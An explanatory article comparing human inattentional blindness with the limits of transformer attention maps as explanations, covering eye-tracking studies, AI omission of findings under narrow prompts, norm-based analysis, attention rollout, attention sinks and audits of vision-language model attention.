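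These results are for groups, since each person can be surprised only once. The 63.6% in the first experiment could mean that everyone who said no had a faint impression of the line, or that about 27% of them knew the side and the rest guessed. Nartker and colleagues favour the view that awareness comes in degrees. Even the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance at locating the line, which supports this view.

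The line appeared away from the cross that people were judging, so this is evidence about whether people process things they don't report, not about fixation. It still matters for the gorilla study, because a radiologist who looked at the gorilla and denied seeing it may have taken in something from it. We therefore can't conclude from the denial alone that the gaze record was misleading.

### Eyes on the page and on the road

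Almost everyone has reached the bottom of a page and realised they have no idea what it was about. In *Eye Movements During Mindless Reading*, Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler (2010) tracked the eyes of four students as they read the whole of *Sense and Sensibility* in 12 to 15 one-hour sessions each. The students pressed a key whenever they caught themselves zoning out, and every two to four minutes the computer also asked whether they had been zoning out. They caught themselves 22.5 times each on average, and said yes to about 9% of the computer's prompts. In those prompted cases, their eyes had kept moving across the text and they hadn't noticed that they had stopped following it.

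Readers' eye movements do seem to change during mindless reading. The students' fixations were longer in the minute or two before they reported zoning out than during normal reading. In the last 2.5 seconds before they caught themselves, they fixated fewer words and looked away from the text more. An observer who uses the timing of fixations as well as their location might therefore detect some mindless reading. But these are averages over four people, and they don't show how often the observer would be wrong.

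Reichle and colleagues also report that the length and frequency of words affected fixations less during mindless reading. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the students had stopped processing the words, because the study had several times as much data for normal reading, which makes it easier for an effect to reach statistical significance. Wherever word length had a significant effect on reading time before the prompts that caught someone zoning out, the effect was larger than in normal reading. The students may have kept recognising words while losing the meaning of the text, or they may have drifted in and out.

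A driver can look at a hazard, presumably see it, and still fail to act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, ran three test-track experiments at Volvo Cars with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes, while reminders from the system kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object, although some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits.

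Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to what the drivers expected. In their account, the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. If so, the failure came after the drivers had processed what they saw. A camera tracking where they looked would have classified all 21 as attentive.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* used a simulator to compare manual driving with supervising a system that steers and controls speed. With the system on, drivers made their first manoeuvre later and left less time before a collision. There was only an isolated difference in when they first looked at a hazard, and it may have been due to chance. The delay therefore seems to have arisen mainly between looking and acting.

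Nursing students showed a similar gap in a simulation described by Hults and colleagues. Forty students cared for a patient who was going into shock from loss of blood and fluid, and 26 of them failed to address the problem despite having looked at the relevant part of the simulation for at least 200 ms. Some may have missed the signs, and others may have seen them without knowing what to do, but we can't distinguish these cases using the gaze record or the lack of a response.

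### What gaze still predicts

Most of these experiments were designed to make people miss what they look at. Some add an object that nobody has reason to expect to a demanding task, and others present a sudden hazard after half an hour of reliable automation. Their failure rates are therefore weak evidence about ordinary looking, in which people mostly look at things because they want to know about them.

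Even in the change-blindness experiment, gaze was a useful guide. With the gaze window, people found the change on 56% of trials, about three times as often as they looked at it and missed it. Chetverikov and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which fixating close to a changing object predicted finding the change well. This is partly because people look at a change once they have found it. But people also find changes more easily when they can move their eyes freely, which suggests that looking helps them find the changes.

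Gaze is good evidence that a person had the opportunity to see something. An observer who also knows what the person was looking for can better judge whether they took it in. If a radiologist is checking for breast tumours and their eyes rest on a 9 cm mass, they have very probably seen it, but the same fixation is much weaker evidence if they are counting lung nodules.

### AI models that omit what they can report

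*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether a narrow task also makes AI models leave things out. Shin wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding such as a collapsed lung, and gave each scenario to four models with different instructions. When told to report all significant findings, the models mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, OpenAI's GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

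In an image test closer to the gorilla experiment, Shin placed a yellow star or a faint disc on chest images and asked the models either to count pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw. While counting ribs, neither OpenAI model ever mentioned the star, and the two Anthropic models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, all four models mentioned it in 79% to 96% of cases. In a smaller test with 24 of the text scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 reported the dangerous finding in at least 83% of cases even under narrow instructions, while GPT-5 never reported it in the answers it completed.

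The models' behaviour resembles people's. In both cases, a narrow task suppresses the report of something important, and a broader request brings it back, as the list of abnormalities did for the radiologists who saw the breast tumour. Doing the assigned task well doesn't prevent the omission. Radiologists who missed the tumour found about as many nodules as those who saw it, and the models completed the nodule work-up in 91% of scenarios. A second reader also seems to help. Shin had another model check GPT-4o mini's reports for omissions, and it recovered the dangerous finding in all 24 scenarios, but it also raised three false alerts in 24 scenarios that had no such finding. For medicine, Hults and colleagues similarly recommend review by people with different expectations.

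The comparison fails on the cause. The usual explanation of inattentional blindness is that people have limited capacity and the task uses it up, so a harder task should make them miss more. A study found this effect when it showed people a video of surgery with a swab at the edge of the picture. Of those who had to count the movements of two instruments, 3 of 39 noticed the swab, compared with 16 of 34 who only watched. In Shin's experiment, a single question about the nodule cut reports of the dangerous finding to nearly zero, but with three questions Claude Haiku 4.5 reported it 88% of the time. The OpenAI models still never reported it. Limited capacity can't easily explain why more work would lead to more reporting. Shin suggests instead that a narrow request makes the model keep its answer narrow, and that longer answers leave room for the other finding.

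A model that leaves out the collapsed lung may therefore have processed it fully and only failed to report it. Some omissions are also just obedience. When told to report only the nodule, all four models left out the dangerous finding every time, and a person who did the same would not be blind to it. Shin replies that the people in the gorilla experiment were following instructions too. But researchers asked those people afterwards whether they had seen anything, and half of them said no. Shin instead gave the models the open instruction in a separate run. Asking the models afterwards would not settle this either. People have to answer from memory once the video is over, but a model still has the scenario in its input and can find the collapsed lung on a second reading.

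## How information travels around attention weights in a transformer

A model's answer doesn't show whether the model processed a finding it left out, so researchers look inside the network. Attention weights are the easiest internal quantity to display, but information can bypass them at almost every step of a transformer's computation. Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. A heatmap usually shows the attention weights of one head or an average over many.

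### The size of the value vectors

An attention head multiplies each value vector by a weight, so an image patch's contribution to the head's output depends on the length of its value vector as well as its weight. Suppose a head puts weight 0.9 on a patch of sky whose value vector has length 0.1, and weight 0.1 on a pedestrian whose value vector has length 5. The sky contributes a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the output, and the pedestrian contributes one of length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A heatmap of the weights shows the sky nine times as bright as the pedestrian, although the pedestrian's contribution is more than five times as large.

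In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone, which they call norm-based analysis. A head also passes its output through a further matrix before adding it to the residual stream, so they include that step:

$$f(x_j) = (x_j W^V + b^V)\,W^O, \qquad \text{contribution of token } j = \alpha_j \,\lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

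Here $x_j$ is the vector at token $j$, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ is the further matrix.

They applied this to BERT, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. In an average head, the lengths typically varied by about 22% around their mean, so the correction is often modest. In the most variable head, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

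The correction matters most for the separator, a marker that BERT's input format places after each passage. Separators drew very large weights but contributed little, because the more weight a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens). This explains why BERT's predictions hardly changed when other researchers had earlier altered the weights on separators. Vector length also reduces the contribution of common words. Rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while a word's rarity had almost no relation to its attention weight.

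The length of a token's contribution still doesn't show whether later layers use it. In the earlier braking example, the car braked when the two entries of its vector summed to more than 1.5. A contribution of (3, −3) has a length of 4.2 but wouldn't change that sum. Norm-based analysis therefore removes one source of error from a heatmap, but the heatmap doesn't establish what caused the decision.

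### The residual path

In the braking example, the residual stream already held (0, 2), which has length 2, and attention added (0.67, 0.24), which has length 0.71. A heatmap of that layer's attention describes only the smaller vector. The stream also receives the outputs of the feed-forward networks, which attention weights don't describe.

The robot-control method STAR smooths the late additions to the stream, which provides a test of how much can change there without showing in the attention maps. Zhao and colleagues compared the maps with and without STAR's steering in π0.5, a robot-control model from Physical Intelligence. The late-layer maps looked much the same, and the share of attention on the object the robot had to handle stayed close to its original value in every layer.

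Steering did change the stream itself. Zhao and colleagues replaced the object's pixels with the image's average colour and measured how far this moved the vector from which the model computes its action, as a fraction of the vector's length. In layer 18, the figure was 0.056 without steering and 0.087 with it. The late layers had become about 55% more sensitive to the object, but the attention maps did not show this change.

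Much of that increase also appeared in the controls, in which the researchers masked background areas or scattered pixels of the same total size as the object. Masking the object moved the vector 1.8 times as far as the stronger control did without steering, and 2.0 times as far with it. These ratios imply that sensitivity to the controls rose by about 42%. Steering thus seems to have made the late layers more responsive to the image in general, and a little more to the object in particular.

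The average gain of 4.0 percentage points in task success comes from four comparisons on two sets of simulated tasks, SimplerEnv and LIBERO-PRO. Zhao and colleagues also tried a method that uses attention to find distracting image tokens and removes them.

| Model and tasks | Unmodified | Distracting tokens removed | Residual stream steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.5, SimplerEnv | 41.0% | 40.0% | 46.3% |
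| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 30.3% | 34.3% | 36.0% |
| GR00T-N1.5, LIBERO-PRO | 40.3% | 40.3% | 43.2% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-PRO | 48.2% | 47.7% | 50.1% |

Removing tokens based on attention gained only 0.6 points on average. But π0.5, the model whose attention maps the researchers compared, improved by just 1.9 points. Nearly all of that gain came from tasks with changed goals or target objects, where success rose from 6.8% to 18.8%. Success fell slightly in three of the other four groups of tasks. On a real robot, π0.5 put a pear in a bowl in 19 of 40 attempts with steering and 17 of 40 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence that performance can improve without a visible change in attention is therefore weaker than the evidence that the hidden state can change without one.

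### Positions that hold other positions' content

An attention heatmap shows each weight on the image patch or word that was originally at that position. After the first layer, the position also contains information from other positions, so the weight no longer identifies where the information came from.

For *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to count letters. It has two layers with one head each. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it has to produce 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. In the first layer, the "v" after the bar attends to the earlier ones and collects the count. In the second, the colon attends almost entirely to that last "v" and takes in the count, but the letter's identity is largely lost. The colon's vector hardly changed when the letter was different but the count was the same. Someone who saw only the second layer's attention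 map would wrongly conclude that the colon took in the letter.

Huang and colleagues confirmed this path by replacing the heads' outputs with those from a string that differed in one character. When they used strings of different lengths, they found that the network also used position as a cue, since longer strings tend to have higher counts. A map of attention between letters does not show this cue.

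### Tracing weights back to the input

The standard attempt to repair both problems is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. It averages the heads in each layer, assumes that every position keeps half of its old content and takes half from attention, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

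$A^{(l)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer $l$, and the identity matrix $I$ represents each position's link to itself. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that this multiplies the weights along each path from an input to a later position, then adds the products.

Suppose that in layer 1 the patch showing the car ahead puts weight 0.8 on the traffic light and 0.2 on itself, while the decision position attends only to itself. In layer 2, the decision position puts 0.9 on the car patch, 0.1 on itself and none on the light. Under rollout, the car patch is 0.4 light and 0.6 car after layer 1, and the decision position takes 0.45 of its content from that patch in layer 2. The light's share of the decision position is therefore 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18.

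That figure depends heavily on the assumption of equal mixing. If every position instead kept three parts of old content for each part of new, roughly as in the braking example, the light's share would be 0.225 × 0.2 = 0.045. Rollout uses the same half-and-half split at every position in every layer, regardless of the proportions in which the network actually mixes old and new content.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer network that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Raw attention in the first layer had a correlation nearly as high, at 0.69, which makes sense because each position there still holds its own word.

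Other tests were less favourable to rollout. When the researchers measured a word's importance by gradients (how strongly a small change in the word's vector shifts the output), the last-layer figures were 0.46 for raw attention and 0.54 for rollout. In a larger model that classifies sentence sentiment, they were 0.09 and 0.13 respectively. Rollout helped a great deal only in one small model under one measure, and Abnar and Zuidema themselves urge caution because of the simplifications.

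Rollout also ignores the size of value vectors and everything the feed-forward networks do. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "information flow" to mean only what rollout encodes, not how the hidden states evolve. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout also produces the same map whichever answer scores highest. Rollout therefore cannot distinguish the evidence for braking from the evidence for driving on.

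In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) address several of these problems. They measure how much each position contributes to the next layer, instead of assuming a half, and track the effect on a particular answer. Each word the model might produce next has a score, called a logit. In their example, one position adds 10 to the logit of "time" and another adds 4. The word "upon" makes up half of the content at the position that adds 10 and a quarter at the other, so it contributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 in total.

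To evaluate the method, they checked whether it pointed to the word that grammatically determines the verb, such as "report" in "A report about the Impressionists has". It did so more often than gradients or word removal did. But this largely tests plausibility, since a model can choose the right verb for other reasons. In that sentence, removing words one at a time did not single out "report". The removals may have left the model with broken sentences, or the model may have relied on "report" less than the grammar suggests.

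### Making the mixing of layers visible

Designers can also build a network so that observers can see how it combines its layers. An ordinary transformer adds every layer's output to the residual stream with a weight of 1. The Attention Residuals architecture instead gives each step a weighted average of earlier states, using softmax weights that an observer can read. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tests whether these weights show which earlier states matter.

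The test used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 200 prompts, each listing two to four names with a value for each. The model picked the value for one name from four options and was right 54% of the time. Javadov set the attention weight of one source to zero, rescaled the others, and recorded the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer.

In the feed-forward steps, the current state had 60% of the weight, and removing it lowered the log-probability by 1.25 nats, which divides the probability by about 3.5. The original input vectors had 23% of the weight, but removing them lowered the log-probability by 6.38 nats, a division by about 590. In both the attention and the feed-forward steps, the most recently completed block of layers had 8% to 10% of the weight, and removing it had no detectable effect.

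Javadov also loaded an ordinary model through the same software. Its weights were displayed in the same format, with an average of 84% on the current state, but they followed a fixed formula regardless of the input. Readers therefore can't tell from the format whether a network learned to use the displayed weights.

This result comes from one small model on an artificial task, and removing a source may have no measurable effect because other routes compensate for it. Still, the disagreement between weight and effect is large, even in a design that makes the mixing explicit. A tester can use visible weights to choose which routes to try first, but still needs interventions to measure their effects.

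### Attention sinks

Softmax weights have to add up to 1 even when nothing in the input is relevant, so a head that responds to pedestrians still has to put its weight somewhere when the road is empty. Many networks put it on one position, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink. Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) trace the sink to this constraint in *Attention Needs to Focus*. They report that the entries of the sink's value vector vary much less than those of other tokens, and that the sink has little influence on the output. Separators in BERT seem to play a similar role. Huang and colleagues found that many heads in the upper layers of GPT-2 XL often attend only to the start of the text, and that their output then contains no information.

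A sink can receive most of the attention shown in a heatmap. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) tested the smallest GPT-2 model on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. In most of the model's layers, tokens in the second half of a passage put 56% of their attention on the first position, compared with about 3% if they had spread it evenly.

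The cause lies in how GPT-2 handles position. The model adds a learned vector to each token to encode where it is, and the feed-forward network in the first layer turns the vector for position 1 into one with a few enormous entries. The model also adds a constant, the query bias, to every query. If $\tilde q_i$ is the part of the query that depends on the content at position $i$, and $b$ is the bias, the score for attending to position 1 is

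$$(\tilde q_i + b)\cdot k_1 = \tilde q_i \cdot k_1 + b \cdot k_1$$

The enormous entries make $b \cdot k_1$ very large, and this term is the same for every $i$. Every position therefore tends strongly to attend to position 1, whatever either of them contains.

Ran-Milo and colleagues confirmed this by intervention. Setting the query bias to zero cut the sink's share of attention from 56% to 25%. When they gave the first token the second token's position vector, the share fell to 2%. Erasing the first token's identity left the share at 56%, so readers can infer almost nothing about the first word from its brightness on a GPT-2 heatmap.

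Other models have sinks despite lacking one or another of these components, so no single mechanism explains all sinks. Fu and colleagues found support for this by feeding models the same word repeatedly. The sink persisted in GPT-2 but vanished in Llama 2 and Bloom, which encode position differently. Researchers have also found sinks in models that process images, so a bright patch of sky may be a sink.

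Deleting the sink from a heatmap and rescaling the rest can make the heatmap more misleading. Suppose the pedestrian head puts 0.95 of its attention on the sink, 0.04 on a post that vaguely resembles a person, and 0.01 elsewhere. After rescaling, the post has 80% of the attention, although the head has contributed almost nothing.

Fu and colleagues instead changed the softmax so that a head can attend to nothing. Their version adds a learned offset to each weight and sets negative results to zero. The offset starts at minus an equal share of the attention, which is −0.25 for four tokens. Four weights of 0.25 then all become zero, so the head outputs zero, while weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.45, 0, 0 and 0. In trained models that also used a new way of encoding position, nearly 60% of all weights were exactly zero. A version with 340 million parameters averaged 48.0% on a set of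 reasoning tests, compared with 47.3% for a standard transformer, so removing the sink did not make the model worse at this small scale.

### What a head reveals about tokens it ignores

The routes so far operate after the network has computed its attention weights. Information can also enter through the weights themselves, because queries and keys determine them, and the softmax compares every token with all the others.

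Huang and colleagues found a case of this with InversionView, their method for reading what a vector inside a network encodes. The method involves finding other inputs that produce nearly the same vector. The vector encodes only what those inputs have in common. A second model generates candidate inputs, and the researchers run them through the original network to measure how close their vectors are to the first one.

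InversionView trained a two-layer network to add three-digit numbers with 98% accuracy. To produce the first digit of the answer, the network needs to know whether the tens digits add up to 10 or more and carry a 1. One head in the first layer supplies this information to the position of the equals sign. For one sum, the head attended almost only to an 8 in the tens place of the second number. No layer had yet mixed the tokens, so the value vector it collected from there could contain only that 8. But in the inputs that InversionView generated, the other tens digit was always between 4 and 8, so the head's output encoded the approximate size of a digit it had barely attended to.

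In a simplified version, the 8 has a score of 5. If the other tens digit is 4 or more, it scores 0, so the 8 gets a weight of 0.99 and the output is almost purely "8". If the other digit is 3 or less, it also scores 5, so each digit gets a weight of 0.5 and the output is a blend. An almost pure "8" therefore occurs only when the other digit is at least 4. To check this in the real network, Huang and colleagues wrote sums with a lower digit by hand, and both the attention pattern and the head's output changed markedly.

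Norm-based analysis can't recover the missing digit, because a vector with almost no weight contributes almost nothing, however long it is. Huang and colleagues weighted attention patterns by value size and found that this made a negligible difference. An observer would have to know what the head would have done with another digit, and a single heatmap doesn't show that.

This is one example from a tiny network. Replacing the head's output with its output from a sum with different tens digits affected the answer, so the network uses that output. But the experiment changed both tens digits at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the digit the head did not attend to.

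### Why a head attends where it does

To interpret attention properly, an observer therefore needs to know why the weights came out as they did. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a method for this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They break down the residual stream into features, directions that tend to correspond to a recognisable concept such as "yellow" or "name of an aunt or uncle". If the stream at the query position is a sum of features $u_m$ with strengths $a_m$, and the stream at the key position is a sum of features $w_n$ with strengths $c_n$, then the attention score before the softmax is

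$$s = \sum_{m,n} a_m\, c_n\; u_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, w_n \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is the part of the score that comes from one pair of features. Ranking the terms shows which pairs drew the head to that position, and Kamath and colleagues call this query-key attribution.

The researchers applied their analysis to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models. When a text has mentioned Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". An earlier version of the analysis showed only that the model had attended to the first "Sally". The new version showed that the attention heads responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature in the keys of the relevant heads, the model produced common aunt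 names instead of repeating "Sally". They had to do this in 3% to 10% of all heads, partly because other heads took over when some stopped attending.

In another case, Kamath and colleagues asked the model, as yes-or-no questions, whether a banana is yellow and then whether it is red. One group of heads attended strongly from the colour to "banana" when the colour matched the fruit, and a different group did so when it didn't. The answer thus depended on which heads attended to "banana", but a heatmap averaged over all heads could look the same for both questions. To test this, they weakened "yellow" and added "red" on the query side of these heads. Attention moved from one group to the other, and the model's answer changed from yes to no. Strengthening the output of even one such head could change the answer.

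This meets the standard of intervention much better than a heatmap does, but only for the prompts the researchers chose. The method explains attention scores, but the final weights also depend on how a position's score compares with all the others, and finding which competing positions mattered still takes manual inspection. The method also leaves part of the stream unexplained. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Kamath and colleagues found that the heads attended to the option with a "correct answer" feature. They could not fully trace how the model had identified the correct option, because the error terms hid the inputs from other positions.

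## What experiments say about attention maps as explanations

Information can bypass attention weights, so an attention map can mislead. Since 2019, researchers have been testing how often maps mislead in practice, first in networks that classify text and more recently in vision-language models.

### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace started the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). Most of their networks read a text word by word, averaged the results using attention weights, and then classified the text. In one test, they compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: its gradient, and the change in the output when they left the word out. Suppose a network is 95% sure that "a dull and lifeless film" is a negative review. If leaving out "dull" lowers this to 70%, but leaving out "film" lowers it only to 94%, a map that is brightest on "film" looks wrong.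 In most of the tasks they tried, attention agreed only weakly with the other measures.

In their second test, they kept the trained network fixed and searched for very different attention weights that left its prediction almost unchanged, and they usually found some. For example, suppose "dull" and "lifeless" each supply 3 units of evidence for a negative review, and the other words supply none. Weights of 0.8 on "dull" and 0.1 on "lifeless" give 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.8. A reader would credit the prediction to "dull" from one heatmap and to "lifeless" from the other, although the prediction is the same.

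In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith tested attention more directly by setting weights to zero, rescaling the rest, and checking whether the network changed its decision. Erasing the largest weight usually did not change the decision, and gradients often predicted the effect of an erasure better than the weights did. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance. Kadem and Zheng report in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) that removing words with little attention sometimes caused catastrophic failures.

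*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) objected that Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights were unfair, because they were tailored to one text at a time and forced on a network that had learned to work with others. Since a network learns its attention together with everything else, Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a fair alternative is a whole trained network that makes the same predictions with different attention weights. They trained such networks and found that how far the attention weights could diverge depended heavily on the dataset. They also gave the original attention weights to a simpler network that handled each word separately. This network did better with the original weights than with those from an alternative network, which suggests that the original weights contained real information about which words matter.

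Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that whether attention maps count as explanations depends on what "explanation" means. Finding a second explanation for a decision doesn't refute the first if an explanation only has to be a reasonable account, but it is a serious problem if an explanation has to be the one true account of how the network decided. Kadem and Zheng credit them with separating plausible explanations from faithful ones.

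Jain and Wallace showed that a prediction doesn't single out one attention map. In the film example this is a mild problem, since both maps highlight a word that supports the verdict. Serrano and Smith's result is more troubling, because the brightest word may not affect the decision at all. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights are still informative in some networks, so each network needs its own test. Developers can also train a network to predict accurately while displaying misleading weights, and a sensible-looking map doesn't rule this out.

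### Sharp attention and correct answers

People often take a tightly focused attention heatmap as a sign that a vision-language model's answer is right. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three fairly small open models, LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. It measured focus by counting the separate clusters of strongly attended image patches and by calculating the map's entropy, which is low when a few patches receive most of the attention.

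Neither the number of clusters nor entropy predicted whether an answer was correct. Across 3,090 questions, their correlations with correctness were 0.001 and −0.012, and the confidence intervals rule out correlations stronger than about 0.05. But when the researchers hid the 30% of image patches that received the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma.

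Both results can be true because they involve different comparisons. The correlation compares different questions to test whether the model is right more often when its attention is sharper. Masking compares the model's answers to the same questions with and without the attended patches. For example, a model might always attend tightly to the object in the question but misjudge its colour 30% of the time. Its maps would be equally sharp for right and wrong answers, so the correlation would be zero. Hiding the object would still lower its accuracy, because the model would have to guess the colour.

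The near-zero correlation shows that people shouldn't treat a sharp map as a sign of a correct answer, but it doesn't show that the maps are unfaithful. A faithful map of a wrong answer would show whatever evidence misled the model, and could be as sharp as any other. The two measures also ignore where the attention falls, so a tight focus on the wrong object counts as sharp. And 2,000 of the questions were about counting or spatial relations, for which a model may need to attend to several places.

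The masking result is only weak evidence that the maps are faithful. Hiding 30% of a picture would probably lower accuracy somewhat whichever patches a researcher chose, so the important figure is how much further accuracy falls than it would with random patches.

Mann and colleagues found that other signals inside the models predicted correctness better than attention did. They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A classifier that used attention from all 32 layers of one model reached 0.725, while one that used a single layer's hidden state reached 0.956. A companion paper on the same questions, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), reports that the hidden-state method scored lower on two other benchmarks, between 0.72 and 0.85. On both, PaliGemma's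 own confidence predicted correctness better. Agreement between repeated answers was also a useful signal. When a model was asked the same question ten times and all ten answers agreed, they were right 90.8% of the time.

### The right place and the wrong answer

The location an attention map highlights could still be useful even if the map's sharpness isn't. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pictures on which people had marked the region containing the evidence for each answer. In the deeper layers of several vision-language models, patches inside the marked region received much more attention than those outside it, even when the model answered wrongly. In one example, the model attended to the right part of the picture but answered with something that wasn't there, apparently because the phrase "nano receiver" often occurs in text near the brand name "Logitech".

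Attention to a region doesn't show what a model extracted from it, so attention alone can't establish that the models saw the evidence and then disregarded it, as the title suggests. A model might attend to a label and fail to make out the letters. To test whether the attention was useful, Liu and colleagues used only about 100 examples to pick the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the marked regions. They used the attention in those layers to highlight part of each picture, then ran the model again on the altered picture. Accuracy rose consistently, so the attention had located evidence that the model could use better than it had. But highlighting also plays down the rest of the picture, so the improvement doesn't show whether the model had extracted the evidence the first time.

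Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-Faith Bench*, found similar errors when they asked models to describe the differences between two nearly identical pictures. In some cases, a model paid almost no attention to the changed object and seemed to guess. In others, it attended to the changed object but described the wrong attribute. A map can therefore help an observer spot the first kind of error, but not the second. Gaze records have the same limitation, as the crashes in the Volvo experiments showed.

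### An audit of chest X-ray models

In July 2026, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, examined whether attention maps show which parts of an X-ray a model used. They studied three versions of Google's MedGemma (the original and two fine-tuned ones), the radiology model LLaVA-RAD and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL. They used three tests:

- **Boxes.** Radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings in 637 X-rays. The researchers measured how much the brightest parts of each map overlapped with these boxes, and compared this with boxes that they had shifted, moved far away or resized at random.
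- **Outlines.** For 643 other X-rays with precise outlines of the abnormal areas, they measured how much of each map lay inside the outline. They compared this with shuffled maps.
- **Occlusion.** They covered one patch at a time with grey and recorded how much the model's support for its answer fell. They then checked whether the patches that mattered were those with the most attention.

Sadanandan and Behzadan included two X-ray classifiers as positive controls, because if every model had failed, the tests might have been at fault. Both classifiers are convolutional networks without attention weights, so their maps came from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method.

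None of the vision-language models passed. The original MedGemma's overlap score was 0.037 for the true boxes, lower than for any of the three kinds of control box (0.042 to 0.052). In the occlusion test, the rank correlation between attention and a patch's effect was −0.098 for the original MedGemma, −0.050 and −0.168 for the main fine-tuned versions, and −0.117 for Qwen3-VL, so patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less. LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time, so the effects its attention correlated with were close to zero.

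Both classifiers beat the shuffled maps on every measure in the outline test, and Sadanandan and Behzadan count them as having passed. But the classifiers differ less from the vision-language models than this suggests. One classifier did about as well as ordinary attention in the more heavily fine-tuned MedGemma. Its brightest point fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, and 20.9% of its map's total weight was there, compared with 42.9% and 21.4% for MedGemma. The evidence against the vision-language models therefore comes mainly from the boxes and the occlusion test.

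The occlusion test is also weak for findings that span many patches, such as an enlarged heart. Covering one patch may change little even if the model relied on the heart, which could lower the correlation with attention. On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. The evidence indicates that these maps are a poor guide to what the models used, but it does not show that attention systematically avoids the important areas.

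A model can also use the right region without having a trustworthy map. The audit included CheXagent, a chest X-ray specialist whose attention the researchers could not access. They covered the radiologists' boxes and, for comparison, random areas of the same size. Covering the boxes reduced the model's support for its answer much more on one dataset, but on another there was no clear difference between the two. Even evidence that a model uses the right region may therefore apply only to the kind of images tested.

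### A map that passes a masking test

*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) provides the most favourable masking result, using a system built on Qwen3-VL. The system first writes down something it needs to check in the picture. A separate module then attends to the picture and condenses the result into 32 vectors, which the language model receives before it continues. The system can repeat this several times for one question.

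Zhu and colleagues tested the module's attention on V\* Bench, which asks about small details and the relative positions of objects.

| Picture | Accuracy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 83.8% | – |
| Random regions masked | 77.7% | −6.1 |
| Most attended regions masked | 36.5% | −47.3 |

Masking the attended regions reduced accuracy nearly eight times as much as masking the same number of random ones. The comparison with random masks makes this much better evidence than a drop in accuracy alone.

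The training probably helps explain the result. Zhu and colleagues rewarded the module for matching another vision-language model's estimated map of the relevant parts of the picture, but only when the system's final answer was correct. Ordinary models receive no such training, so their attention is less likely to settle on the parts of the picture that a person would need.

But the test doesn't show that the information reached the answer through the module's attention. Masking a region hides it from every part of the system, including the language model, which also receives the picture. If the question is about the colour of a small flag and the flag is covered, no model can see the answer. An unrelated object detector that drew a box around the flag would pass the same test. To find out whether the module's attention carried the information, a tester would have to hide the flag from the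 module alone and give the language model the full picture.

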